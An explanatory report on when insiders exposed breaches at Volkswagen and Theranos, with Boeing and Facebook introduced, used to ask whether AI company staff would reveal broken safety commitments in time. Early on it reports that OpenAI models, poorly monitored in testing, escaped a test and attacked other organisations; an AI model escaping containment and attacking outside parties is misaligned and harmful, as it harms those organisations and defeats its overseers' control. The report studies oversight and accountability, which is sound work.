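# When insiders exposed Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and Facebook, and what their timing suggests for AI developers' broken commitments

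## What has to be dated to say whether an insider spoke in time?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft, and some have promised to stop work on a model whose dangers they cannot contain. If one of these companies broke such a promise, its staff would probably know before anyone else. Would they reveal it early enough to matter?

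There are only a few cases from AI companies so far, all of them recent. The cases of Volkswagen, Boeing, Theranos and Facebook are older and better documented. Employees at all four companies knew of serious breaches months or years before the public did, and courts, legislators and journalists have since worked out much of who knew what and when. Here, a breach is conduct that breaks a law, a regulator's condition or a company's own public promise, and an insider is a current or former employee or contractor who learned of a breach through their work.

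To say whether an insider spoke in time, we have to date the internal warning, the harm and the public disclosure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives wanted the tests to go ahead quickly so that the release would be on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked other organisations. The employees spoke before the harm if an e-mail to executives counts as speaking, but the public could not read about the e-mails until the end of September 2026, after the attacks.

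### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary pledges to the US government, and nine more companies signed later. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text. The pledges include red-teaming models (deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour), restricting access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to staff whose jobs require it, and publishing a report on each major new model.

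Sixteen organisations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive copy, commits each of them to publish a safety framework and set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

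Anthropic had already published a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted largely of if-then commitments: if a model gained a certain ability, such as enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported, and published its reasons. Whatever one thinks of that decision, openly withdrawing a promise is not a breach in the sense used here, and it leaves no hidden fact for an insider to reveal.

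Many revisions are harder to see. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. By a strict standard, the developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if naming the general class of commitment counts, even without the substance or direction of the change. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. (Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.) Anyone who wants to date a breach therefore first has to establish what the promise was on the day in question.

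A developer that breaks its safety framework may now also be breaking the law. Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### Why outsiders often cannot check

Outsiders can easily check some promises. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such case. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents that accompanied the next releases. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. The Midas Project could check the promise without an insider because it concerned something that OpenAI would publish.

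Promises about what happens inside a company are harder for outsiders to check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence, published by the companies before the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met them. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero, which means only that the search found no adequate public evidence. A company with that score may guard its weights well and have good reason not to disclose how. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that does nothing, and nobody set up a way to find out.

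The company frameworks have the same weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores twelve developers against 65 criteria, notes that published documents alone cannot show whether developers act on their commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

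In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, without effective government oversight, people like them were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Korbak, Wang and Balesni made a similar claim in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, saying that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". Both groups had a stake in the matter. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had less of one, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts whistleblower protection among the main ways to make the industry more transparent, and it describes "systemic opacity in key areas".

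### The four companies

**Volkswagen.** US law limited the nitrogen oxides that a diesel car could emit and prohibited defeat devices, which are software or hardware that weakens a vehicle's emissions controls outside official tests. Volkswagen advertised its diesels as clean, but it had fitted about eleven million of them worldwide with software that detected official tests and weakened the controls on the road.

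**Boeing.** The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing for accurate information about the 737 MAX when it decided what training pilots would need. Boeing employees misled the agency about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

**Theranos**, a Californian company, promised a wide range of accurate blood tests using a few drops from a finger. Federal rules also required its laboratory to meet quality standards. Its own device could perform only a small share of the tests it offered, and the company ran most tests on other makers' machines. Some patients received unreliable results.

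Facebook told the public that its content rules applied to everyone, while an internal programme shielded many prominent users from them. Its researchers also found that Instagram, which it owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, but no clear rule forbade this harm. The case therefore includes both misleading statements and harms that were not breaches. For those harms, the dates can show only how long staff knew that people were being hurt.

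### Six dates and two lags

The same six dates apply to every case. The right-hand column of the table shows them for a hypothetical AI developer that promises to run a filter blocking requests for help with breaking into computers, then releases a model without the filter.

| Date | What it marks | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| First knowledge | The earliest date on which documents or testimony show that an employee understood the breach | 1 February 2027: an engineer learns that the coming release will have no filter |
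| Internal warning | An objection or report to a manager, a board or a company channel | 15 February: the engineer tells a manager |
| Onset of harm | The date on which the breach first injured people or exposed them to the danger | 1 March (thefts) or 10 June (attack); see below |
| Outside disclosure | The first time an insider tells a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider | 1 August: the engineer writes to a regulator |
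| Public exposure | The date on which the public could first read of the breach, whoever revealed it | 1 September: a newspaper reports it |
| Corrective action | The step that stopped or reduced the harm, such as a grounding, a sales stop or a laboratory ban | 1 October: the company switches the filter on |

The disclosure lag is the time from first knowledge to outside disclosure, here six months. The response lag is the time from outside disclosure to corrective action, here two months. Separating them matters because different people control them. Staff decide when to take a concern outside the company, though under pressures that the company largely sets. The speed of corrective action then depends on regulators, editors and executives.

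The disclosure lag starts when any employee first understands the breach, but the person who eventually speaks may have joined much later. Frances Haugen, who took the Facebook documents to the authorities and the press, joined the company only in 2019. A long lag therefore describes the organisation and does not show that a particular whistleblower hesitated. Public exposure can also come from outsiders. At Volkswagen, outside researchers who measured exhaust on the road found the discrepancy that led regulators to investigate.

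Corrective action taken before harm begins prevents it. Action taken while harm continues spares the people whom the breach would have hurt next. Once the harm is complete, action can no longer reduce it, although exposure may still bring compensation or stop the same thing from happening again.

### One delay, two verdicts

Suppose first that thieves use the unfiltered model for small frauds, and that about 500 people a month lose money from the day of its release, 1 March. When the correction arrives on 1 October, there are about 3,500 victims and the harm is still continuing. The correction is too late for those people but protects everyone who would have been defrauded later. Each month of delay adds about 500 victims, so if the engineer had written to the regulator three months sooner and the response had still taken two months, there would have been about 1,500 fewer.

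In another version of the example, the engineer's dates are the same but the harm is different. Instead of people committing small frauds, one group uses the model on 10 June to shut down a hospital network for a day. The correction comes on 1 October, after the harm is complete. Writing three months sooner would not have helped the hospitals, because the filter would not have been switched on until 1 July. To prevent the attack, the engineer had to write by about 10 April. But if the attackers had waited until November, the engineer would have prevented the attack even after the same six-month delay.

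So when the harm is sudden, whether an insider seems to have spoken in time depends heavily on luck. If the chance of such an attack is 5% in any month, the chance of at least one in the seven months between release and repair is roughly 30%. Most engineers who waited that long would see no attack in that time, and would look prompt afterwards.

Because of the response lag, even an insider who reports immediately can be too late. In the fraud version, an engineer who wrote to the regulator on 1 February, the day of discovery, would have got the filter switched on by 1 April. That is a month after the release, and there would already have been 500 victims.

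"Onset of harm" can also mean either the date people are first exposed to a danger or the date someone is first injured. In the hospital version, the release on 1 March exposed people to the danger, and the injury came in June. The table uses the date of the injury. When the harm is sudden, the gap can be long, as with the 737 MAX, which carried passengers for more than a year before its first crash. If the two dates are far apart, anyone judging whether an insider spoke in time has to say which one they are using.

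### How firm is "first knowledge"?

The date of first knowledge is the least reliable of the six, because nobody records it at the time. Prosecutors, plaintiffs and inquiries reconstruct it years later from e-mails, chat messages and the testimony of people with something to lose. They can date only the earliest surviving evidence, so someone may well have understood the breach sooner, and the true disclosure lag may be longer than the measured one.

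"The company knew" can also mean that one engineer knew. Boeing's 2021 settlement with US prosecutors attributed the deception of the regulator to two technical pilots. A company has reasons to prefer such an account, since it clears the executives, but it may also be true. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, and explained it through what she called structural secrecy. As Zhu summarises the idea, specialisation prevents people in any one part of an organisation from seeing all of its deviations together. Ten people could each know part of a breach without any of them understanding the whole.

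With an if-then promise, staff may not know whether the "if" has come true. Anthropic (2026), explaining its revised policy, wrote that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it was unsure whether they had passed them. The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. If a developer in that position held back a safeguard, honest employees could disagree about whether there was a breach to report.

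Hindsight has the opposite effect, making the measured lag too long. After a disaster, investigators search the archive for messages about the part that failed. They have no reason to collect the equally worried messages about parts that kept working, though a manager at the time received both and had to tell them apart. An engineer's doubt then reads like knowledge. A fair test of an old warning is whether it named the specific fault and gave grounds that the recipient could have checked that week.

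## Volkswagen: why did nine years pass before an employee told a regulator?

In the earliest surviving warning at Volkswagen, from May 2006, an engineer told colleagues in writing that a specific software function served only to cheat emissions tests. Volkswagen had not yet sold any cars with such software in the United States. Nine years and three months passed before an employee told a regulator.

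Most of the dates come from a Statement of Facts that Volkswagen agreed with prosecutors in January 2017, as part of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. Volkswagen admitted these facts and promised not to contradict them in later proceedings, so they are more reliable than an accusation. But the two sides negotiated the text, which covers only breaches of US law and identifies managers by letter, not by name. Its "supervisors" are generally senior employees below the company's management board, and the absence of board members doesn't prove that the board knew nothing.

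### How the cars recognised a test

To sell a new model in the United States, Volkswagen needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California's Air Resources Board issued its own. Both agencies required test results showing that the car's nitrogen oxide emissions stayed below a limit, and the federal limit became much stricter by the 2007 model year. In the official test, the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets it drive in place, and follows a sequence of speeds that the regulators have published.

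Because the test sequence was public, Volkswagen's engineers could write software that recognised it and switched the car between a test mode and a road mode. In road mode, the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

Software that weakens emissions controls can be legal when it is needed to start an engine or protect it from damage, but the manufacturer has to describe and justify it when applying for the certificate. Volkswagen's staff described their emissions technology to the regulators in detail but left out the software that the cars needed to pass the emissions tests.

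Selling diesels to Americans was an important strategic goal for Volkswagen. The managers in charge of the project, known internally as US'07, concluded that they could not build an engine that both met the new emissions limits and attracted enough buyers. Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi faced the same conflict with its larger 3.0-litre engine, which reduced nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust. Injecting enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have taken up luggage space, and more frequent garage visits. Audi's engineers instead made the car inject less whenever it was not being tested.

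### What engineers told their managers

The idea of two modes came from Audi, which gave its version the innocent-sounding name "acoustic function". On 17 May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer e-mailed colleagues in engine development that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used for US'07". The engineer was rejecting the software in its current form, so the e-mail alone leaves some doubt about whether a modified version might have been acceptable.

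That doubt was gone by November. Junior engineers, backed by their own supervisors, objected to the defeat device that autumn, and the matter went up to a supervisor in charge of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting, staff explained the software's purpose and how it worked. The supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. If we count from this meeting instead of the e-mail, the disclosure lag is still eight years and nine months.

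The internal warning did nearly everything such a warning can do, because within months it reached someone who understood the problem and had the authority to stop the project. Anyone who still objected then had to go higher in the company or outside it. The Statement of Facts doesn't describe anyone going outside before 2015.

The argument continued inside Volkswagen in 2007, when technical problems divided the team responsible for meeting the US limits. On 5 October a new head of engine development chaired a meeting that the Statement of Facts calls contentious. The manager let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass US tests only with the defeat device. Six weeks later the manager e-mailed colleagues photographs taken with California's governor at an event promoting the cars as "green diesel".

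Cars with the software went on sale from the 2009 model year. By 2012 some were breaking down, and the engineers suspected the defeat device. They thought the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could stand for long. In July 2012 they explained this to two senior managers in separate meetings, using a document that showed how the software worked. Each manager told them to destroy the document.

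The engineers then made the cheating more precise. The cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. The engineers added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel isn't turned during a dynamometer test. Some employees again expressed concern and asked their superiors for a decision. A senior manager approved the function in April 2013. Volkswagen put it into new cars and later into existing ones during maintenance, telling customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

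Groups of employees discussed the defeat device with managers in 2006, 2007, 2012 and 2013, but apparently none of them told a regulator. The Statement of Facts sets out crimes and says little about why people kept quiet. Besides the usual fear of losing their jobs, two things probably kept them quiet. First, the people who understood the software best had helped to write it, so going to the authorities meant reporting themselves, and each new approval gave them more to report. Second, no outsider was asking about it until 2014. Regulators tested the cars on dynamometers, where they passed, so an engineer at Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg could go for years without having to lie to an official in person.

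### Did someone tell the European Commission in 2011?

A Volkswagen supplier may have disclosed the cheating earlier. In November 2015 the German magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported that the supplier had told the European Commission about it as early as 2011. According to the magazine, the Commission did nothing, and frustrated officials eventually passed the information to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group. AFP's *EU officials were VW whistleblowers* (2015) reports that Mary Nichols, then head of the California Air Resources Board, told the magazine that EU officials had informed the ICCT about possible cheating.

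Nichols's statement supports the story about the ICCT but does not confirm the date or the supplier. AFP named no supplier and cited no document, and two members of the European Parliament made their criticism of the Commission conditional on the report being true. If it is true, the delay before disclosure falls from nine years to about five, and for the next four years a public authority had the information and failed to act on it.

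German newspapers also reported in September 2015 that a Volkswagen technician had warned managers about illegal practices in 2011. The Statement of Facts does not mention this warning. Even if the reports are right, they add little, because managers had already heard the objection in 2006.

### Outsiders measure the exhaust

The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on real roads. The researchers tested three cars, two of them Volkswagens: a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat. They used portable instruments and drove routes typical of city, country and motorway traffic. Both Volkswagens emitted far more than they did on a dynamometer, at worst about 40 times the limit. (Volkswagen later had to promise to test its own cars on the road with the same type of equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and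 Pay $4.3 Billion*, a press release from January 2017.)

The measurements showed that emissions were too high but didn't show why. A faulty part or an unusual way of driving might have been the cause, and Volkswagen took advantage of that uncertainty. Its employees learned of the results in about March 2014 and formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators. In April the task force told a manager responsible for product safety how large the fines could be if the regulators discovered the defeat device. Senior managers decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014 employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical issues explained the results, and the company kept offering "fixes" well into 2015, although it knew the real cause.

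California's regulators, working with the EPA, ran their own tests and asked increasingly specific questions, but they still depended on honest answers. In January 2015 they refused to approve Audi's 3.0-litre cars for the 2016 model year until Audi confirmed that these did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely assured them that the cars did not, and California approved the cars the next day.

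Withholding approval was more effective against the 2.0-litre cars. When the regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models, managers in Germany asked for a briefing, which took place on 27 July 2015. Two employees met a California official in Michigan on 5 August and again kept the defeat device secret. On 18 August managers approved a script for the next meeting that required the employees to keep concealing it, in the hope of getting the 2016 cars certified.

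### 19 August 2015

The next day, in El Monte, California, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed those instructions and told the regulator that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer than on the road.

The Statement of Facts does not name the employee. Jack Ewing, a New York Times reporter, identified him in a book as Stuart Johnson, who headed the Volkswagen office in Michigan that dealt with US regulators. Alberto Ayala, a senior official at the California Air Resources Board, confirmed in the book that Johnson was the first to reveal the software to the agency. The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* says Johnson and Ayala met "several days prior" to a conference the two sides had scheduled for 21 August, while prosecutors place the disclosure "on or about" 19 August. The two accounts may describe the same conversation,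 or Johnson may have spoken to Ayala privately before the formal meeting. Either way, the disclosure lag changes by only a few days.

Johnson had been heavily involved in trying to get the rigged cars certified, according to The Truth About Cars, and later cooperated with prosecutors in return for not being prosecuted in the United States. Ewing got the impression from the documents that Johnson had always felt uneasy. Unlike the engineers in Wolfsburg, Johnson worked in an office that had to deal with the officials the company was deceiving.

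Before the employee's disclosure, the regulators already had the university's measurements, their own tests and the power to keep the 2016 cars off the market, but they didn't know the cause of the high emissions. Volkswagen had given them false explanations for well over a year. On 3 September, fifteen days after the disclosure, a senior manager admitted to the EPA and the California regulator that the 2.0-litre cars contained a defeat device. The EPA published a notice of violation on 18 September, which made the breach public for the first time.

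But Volkswagen already could not sell its 2016 diesels without a convincing explanation, and the regulators' questions were getting closer to the answer. My guess is that Johnson saved the regulators weeks or months, not years.

The case of the 3.0-litre cars supports the same conclusion. On 2 November 2015 the EPA announced that it had found a defeat device in them too. Volkswagen denied it that day, and Audi conceded it on 19 November. No insider is on record as having revealed that device. However, the EPA by then knew what sort of software to look for, partly from the August disclosure.

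### The deleted files

The manager who made the September admission pretended to have only just learned of the defeat device. Meanwhile, colleagues were destroying evidence. In late August an in-house lawyer in Wolfsburg told engineers that Volkswagen's US lawyers were preparing a legal hold, an order to preserve relevant documents, and that they should check their documents. Several engineers took this as advice to delete files before the hold took effect. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an engineering contractor to do the same. One senior manager obtained a hard drive containing managers' e-mails and later asked an assistant to throw it away.

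Volkswagen eventually recovered many of the files, but not necessarily all, so first knowledge may be earlier than May 2006.

### Penalties, recalls and trials

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars with false statements. It agreed to pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. Two earlier settlements, in 2016, came to $14.7 billion for the 2.0-litre cars and $1 billion for the 3.0-litre cars, bringing the US total to about $20 billion. The larger settlement allowed owners to sell their cars back to Volkswagen. An employee had disclosed the scheme against orders. Prosecutors noted that the company itself had not voluntarily disclosed it, but they reduced the fine because the company had cooperated with the investigation.

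Germany's motor transport authority ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars in October 2015, and the first cars went in for repair at the end of January 2016, according to *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017). The response lag was therefore about two months from the disclosure to the recall order, and five to the first repairs. The settlement for US owners came in June 2016, ten months after the disclosure.

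The criminal trials have taken much longer. US prosecutors charged six executives and employees in January 2017, most of whom were then believed to be in Germany. In May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Two received prison terms and two received suspended sentences. All four see themselves as scapegoats and appealed. In early November 2026, *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reported that there was still no sign of when a decision would come. Martin Winterkorn, who lost his post as chief executive because of the scandal, was originally a defendant in the same trial. The court separated his case because of his health and has since provisionally discontinued it because he is unfit to stand trial. He denies any criminal responsibility.

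The last of the five large Braunschweig trials opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees, with hearings planned until December 2028. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the defeat device and failing to stop Volkswagen from making and selling the cars, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The risk of prosecution for doing nothing gives insiders a good reason to speak early, but it also gives someone who has already kept quiet for three years a good reason to stay quiet.

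### How many people did the cheating harm?

Nitrogen oxides help form fine particles and ozone in the air, and both can shorten lives. Nobody can trace a particular death to Volkswagen's diesels, so researchers estimate the number with models. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimates 59 early deaths in the United States from the excess emissions of 2008–2015. Chossière and colleagues used a related method for cars driven in Germany and estimated 1,200 early deaths across Europe, more than half of them outside Germany.

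Both groups started with the number of affected cars and how far people drove them, then used road tests to estimate the excess emissions. They used an atmospheric model to convert these into changes in particle and ozone levels where people live. Finally, they applied epidemiological findings on how much a given increase in exposure raises the risk of death. Kalaugher (2015) reports in *Excess emissions from Volkswagen diesels could cause 59 early US deaths* that fine particles account for 87% of the American deaths.

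| | Cars in the United States | Cars in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Barrett and colleagues | Chossière and colleagues |
| Affected cars | 482,000 | About 2.6 million |
| Excess nitrogen oxides, 2008–2015 | 36.7 kilotonnes | 240 kilotonnes |
| Early deaths from those emissions (95% interval) | 59 (10 to 150) | 1,200 across Europe (130 to 2,800) |
| Early deaths averted by fixing all cars by the end of 2016 | About 130 | 2,700 |

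The European figure is higher partly because there were more cars, and partly because Europe is more densely populated and its air turns more of the nitrogen oxides into fine particles. It leaves out Volkswagens driven in other European countries. An earlier study by Oldenkamp and colleagues did cover the whole continent and arrived at 5,000 early deaths, but with a simpler model that assumed twice as many deaths for each tonne of emissions, as Chossière and colleagues point out. (An estimate of 124,000 deaths from 2025 covers diesel cars from many manufacturers and says nothing about Volkswagen's share.)

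The wide intervals are justified. The German estimate used 21 road measurements from six cars to represent 2.6 million cars. It also counted all emissions above the European limit as excess, although the law at the time required cars to meet that limit only in the laboratory. Many diesels without a proven defeat device emitted more on the road than in the test. Volkswagen's cars might have done so even without the device. If so, the cheating itself caused fewer than 1,200 deaths.

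The bottom row of the table matters most for timing. In both places, the deaths that a prompt recall could still prevent outnumbered those from the emissions up to 2015, because most of the cars had years of driving ahead. So a disclosure nine years late still came before most of the potential harm. The estimate of preventable deaths assumes that repaired cars would meet the limit on the road, but Chossière and colleagues had no reliable data on whether they would.

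Their figures also give a rough estimate of the harm from waiting. They estimate about 5.1 early deaths per kilotonne, and the affected cars in Germany emitted about 48 excess kilotonnes in 2013, the year in which managers approved the steering-wheel check. That is roughly 245 early deaths from one year's driving. A disclosure in November 2006 would have reached the US regulators before they certified any of the cars.

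## Theranos: how did employees' complaints end the blood testing?

A Theranos employee complained to a regulator about six months after the company began testing patients. At Volkswagen, the same step took nine years. The official who replied recognised that what the employee described violated state and federal rules, but the testing continued for another year and a half, so most of the delay at Theranos came after the complaint.

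### What Theranos sold

Elizabeth Holmes was 19 when she founded Theranos in 2003. By October 2015 the finger-prick blood-testing company offered more than 240 tests, and investors valued it at $9 billion.

Carreyrou (2015), in *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology*, the Wall Street Journal article that exposed the company, reported a former senior employee's account of how Theranos ran its tests at the end of 2014. According to the employee, the laboratory ran 15 types of test on the company's own machine, the Edison, about 130 on ordinary commercial machines with blood from the arm, and about 60 more on commercial machines with diluted finger-prick samples. Theranos disputed the figure of 15 but would not give its own. Nguyen (2025), in *Order and Amended Opinion*, the appeals court's ruling in the later criminal cases, wrote that only twelve types of test ever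 ran on the Edison.

A finger prick gave too little blood for a commercial machine, so staff diluted the samples, which could push the concentration of the measured substance below the range the machine was approved for. Blood from a finger also mixes with fluid from the surrounding tissue. Some of the potassium results were so high that, according to one former employee, the patient would have had to be dead.

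### How regulators expect to catch a bad laboratory

In quality control, lab staff run a sample with a known value through a machine and check that the result falls within a set range. If that range is two standard deviations either side of the expected value, a sound machine fails about one check in twenty by chance. Fortune (2016) reported from a federal inspection that 29% of checks on Theranos's Edison machine were out of range in October 2014. For testosterone, the failure rate was 87% in February 2015, according to BioSpace's *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*.

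Another measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of repeated results divided by their average. The protocol that Theranos showed inspectors allowed up to 15% for most results. When the company later had to decide which old results to withdraw, it proposed a cut-off of 30%, according to *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories. If the errors follow a bell curve, a coefficient of 30% means that 19 in 20 results for a patient whose true value is 100 would fall between about 40 and 160.

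In proficiency testing, an outside accredited organisation sends samples to many laboratories several times a year and compares each laboratory's results with the average of its peers. Federal rules require laboratories to handle these samples the same way they handle patients' blood, because otherwise the results wouldn't show how accurate the patients' tests are.

In early 2014, Theranos staff ran some of these samples on both the Edison and commercial machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a prostate cancer test. Senior laboratory employees took both sets of results to Sunny Balwani, the company's president, and one asked which to report. Balwani replied that the samples should never have been run on the Edison and, according to former employees, ordered staff to report only the commercial machines' results. The laboratory was then routinely using the Edison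 for those four tests on patients.

Theranos answered that the Edison had no peer group and that preservatives in the samples could distort its results. This has some merit, since the average of other manufacturers' machines is a poor standard for a machine nobody else owns. But it doesn't excuse sending in results from different equipment, because the passing grades then reflected the performance of the commercial machines rather than the Edison's.

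The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets testing instruments before their makers can sell them to laboratories. Theranos kept the Edison for its own use, so it could start testing patients without FDA approval. The remaining check was inspection by CMS. Inspectors visited the Californian laboratory in December 2013 (Fortune, 2016), but federal officials first examined the devices in August 2015, according to Duhaime-Ross in *Government says theranos lab poses immediate threat to public safety*. Theranos had reportedly hidden them from earlier inspectors.

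### From the first doubts to the first patients

In November 2006 Theranos demonstrated an early device to the drug company Novartis in Switzerland. Carreyrou recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the device often failed and that staff had shown a result recorded in advance. The chief financial officer objected, and Holmes fired him. Ian Gibbons, a biochemist hired by Holmes in 2005, told his wife that nothing was working. He died in May 2013. In later demonstrations, an Edison appeared to analyse visitors' blood but was running an empty program, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other machines.

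For the breach that affected patients, a fair figure for the disclosure lag is about six months, counted from autumn 2013, when Theranos began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies. That is the onset of harm in the sense of exposure, because no patient was in danger before then. Counting from the 2006 demonstration gives a lag of more than seven years, but at that point employees knew only that Theranos was misleading business partners.

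Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory, testified years later that he had asked Holmes to postpone the launch because the laboratory wasn't ready. Theranos went ahead in September.

### Tyler Shultz writes to New York

Tyler Shultz was a recent biology graduate whose grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board. According to KQED, Tyler Shultz noticed that results varied widely when staff reran the same blood, and that the company discarded outlying values from the reports meant to show its tests were reliable. In *Inside a Whistleblower's Ordeal* (Smith, 2025), he recalled that when his team tested themselves for syphilis, more than 20% got a false positive. Michigan Public (2022) reported that he also found staff ran quality audits on purchased equipment instead of Theranos's own device, the Edison.

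Shultz first took his concerns to Holmes, who sent him to a vice-president. The vice-president said further tests had cleared up the ambiguous results. In March 2014, under the alias Colin Ramirez, Shultz wrote to New York state's public-health laboratory about the proficiency testing (PT). An official there, Stephanie Shulman, replied that the practice would break state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT cheating". She referred him to the state's investigators, who received a formal complaint in April and forwarded it to CMS.

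On 11 April Shultz emailed Holmes to complain about doctored research and ignored quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to Balwani, who replied by belittling Shultz's understanding of mathematics and laboratory science, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016). Shultz resigned. He had also told his grandfather George Shultz, a board member, about the allegations within months of the first patient tests, but George Shultz believed Holmes.

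CMS did not inspect the laboratory until autumn 2015, probably in part because the complaint had several weaknesses. Investigators couldn't easily question someone using a false name, and the complaint concerned the handling of test samples, with no injured patient to make it urgent. Theranos also had its argument about peer groups ready. Nobody outside a few government offices knew about the complaint, so nobody asked what had become of it. Still, an inspector could have checked the allegation simply by asking which machine ran patients' vitamin D tests and which one had produced the reported results.

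### Rosendorff and Cheung

Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, left Theranos in late 2014 and began speaking to Carreyrou early the next year. Shultz had seen one part of the laboratory, but Rosendorff knew which tests ran on which machines and heard from doctors who doubted the results. About a dozen doctors and nurses complained to the company in its first year of testing. The Journal also obtained internal e-mails about the proficiency tests, so Theranos could not dismiss the account as a disgruntled employee's claims.

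Erika Cheung ran patients' samples on the Edison in the laboratory. She saw the machine repeatedly fail quality checks, told managers and resigned in 2014, around the same time as Shultz. In September 2015 she wrote to CMS that the laboratory had kept testing patients despite serious problems with the machine's accuracy. Seventeen months had passed since she left. Theranos had put her under legal pressure for part of that time, and the machine had produced results for patients for much of it.

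Carreyrou told an interviewer in 2022 that he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung. He described Shultz and Cheung as corroborating sources. Rosendorff knew more than either of them, but a newspaper facing a $9 billion company and its lawyers needed more than one witness.

### The company's response to its critics

Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets. *Bad Blood* describes how the company's lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house in 2015 and pressed him for months to sign statements, but he refused. His parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. According to the book, private investigators followed both Shultz and Cheung. In the summer of 2015, a stranger handed Cheung a letter that threatened a lawsuit and was addressed to a temporary home she had told almost nobody about.

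Theranos also pressured people outside the company. After Gibbons's widow talked to the Journal, a Theranos lawyer threatened to sue her. Carreyrou reported that company representatives visited doctors and patients who had spoken to him and asked them to sign prepared statements saying the newspaper had misrepresented them. Two signed and one refused.

### What finally stopped the testing

The FDA forced the first real restriction. One of its inspectors judged that the tiny tube Theranos used for finger-prick blood was an uncleared medical device. In autumn 2015 the company stopped taking finger-prick samples for all but one test. The Edison depended on those samples, so this ended nearly all of its use on patients.

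It is unclear how much the three insiders contributed to this. Federal officials began examining the devices in August, before Cheung wrote to CMS and before the Journal published anything. Theranos had itself drawn the FDA's attention by applying for clearance of more than 120 tests. But the Journal had been asking Holmes for an interview since at least May, and officials may have heard about its investigation.

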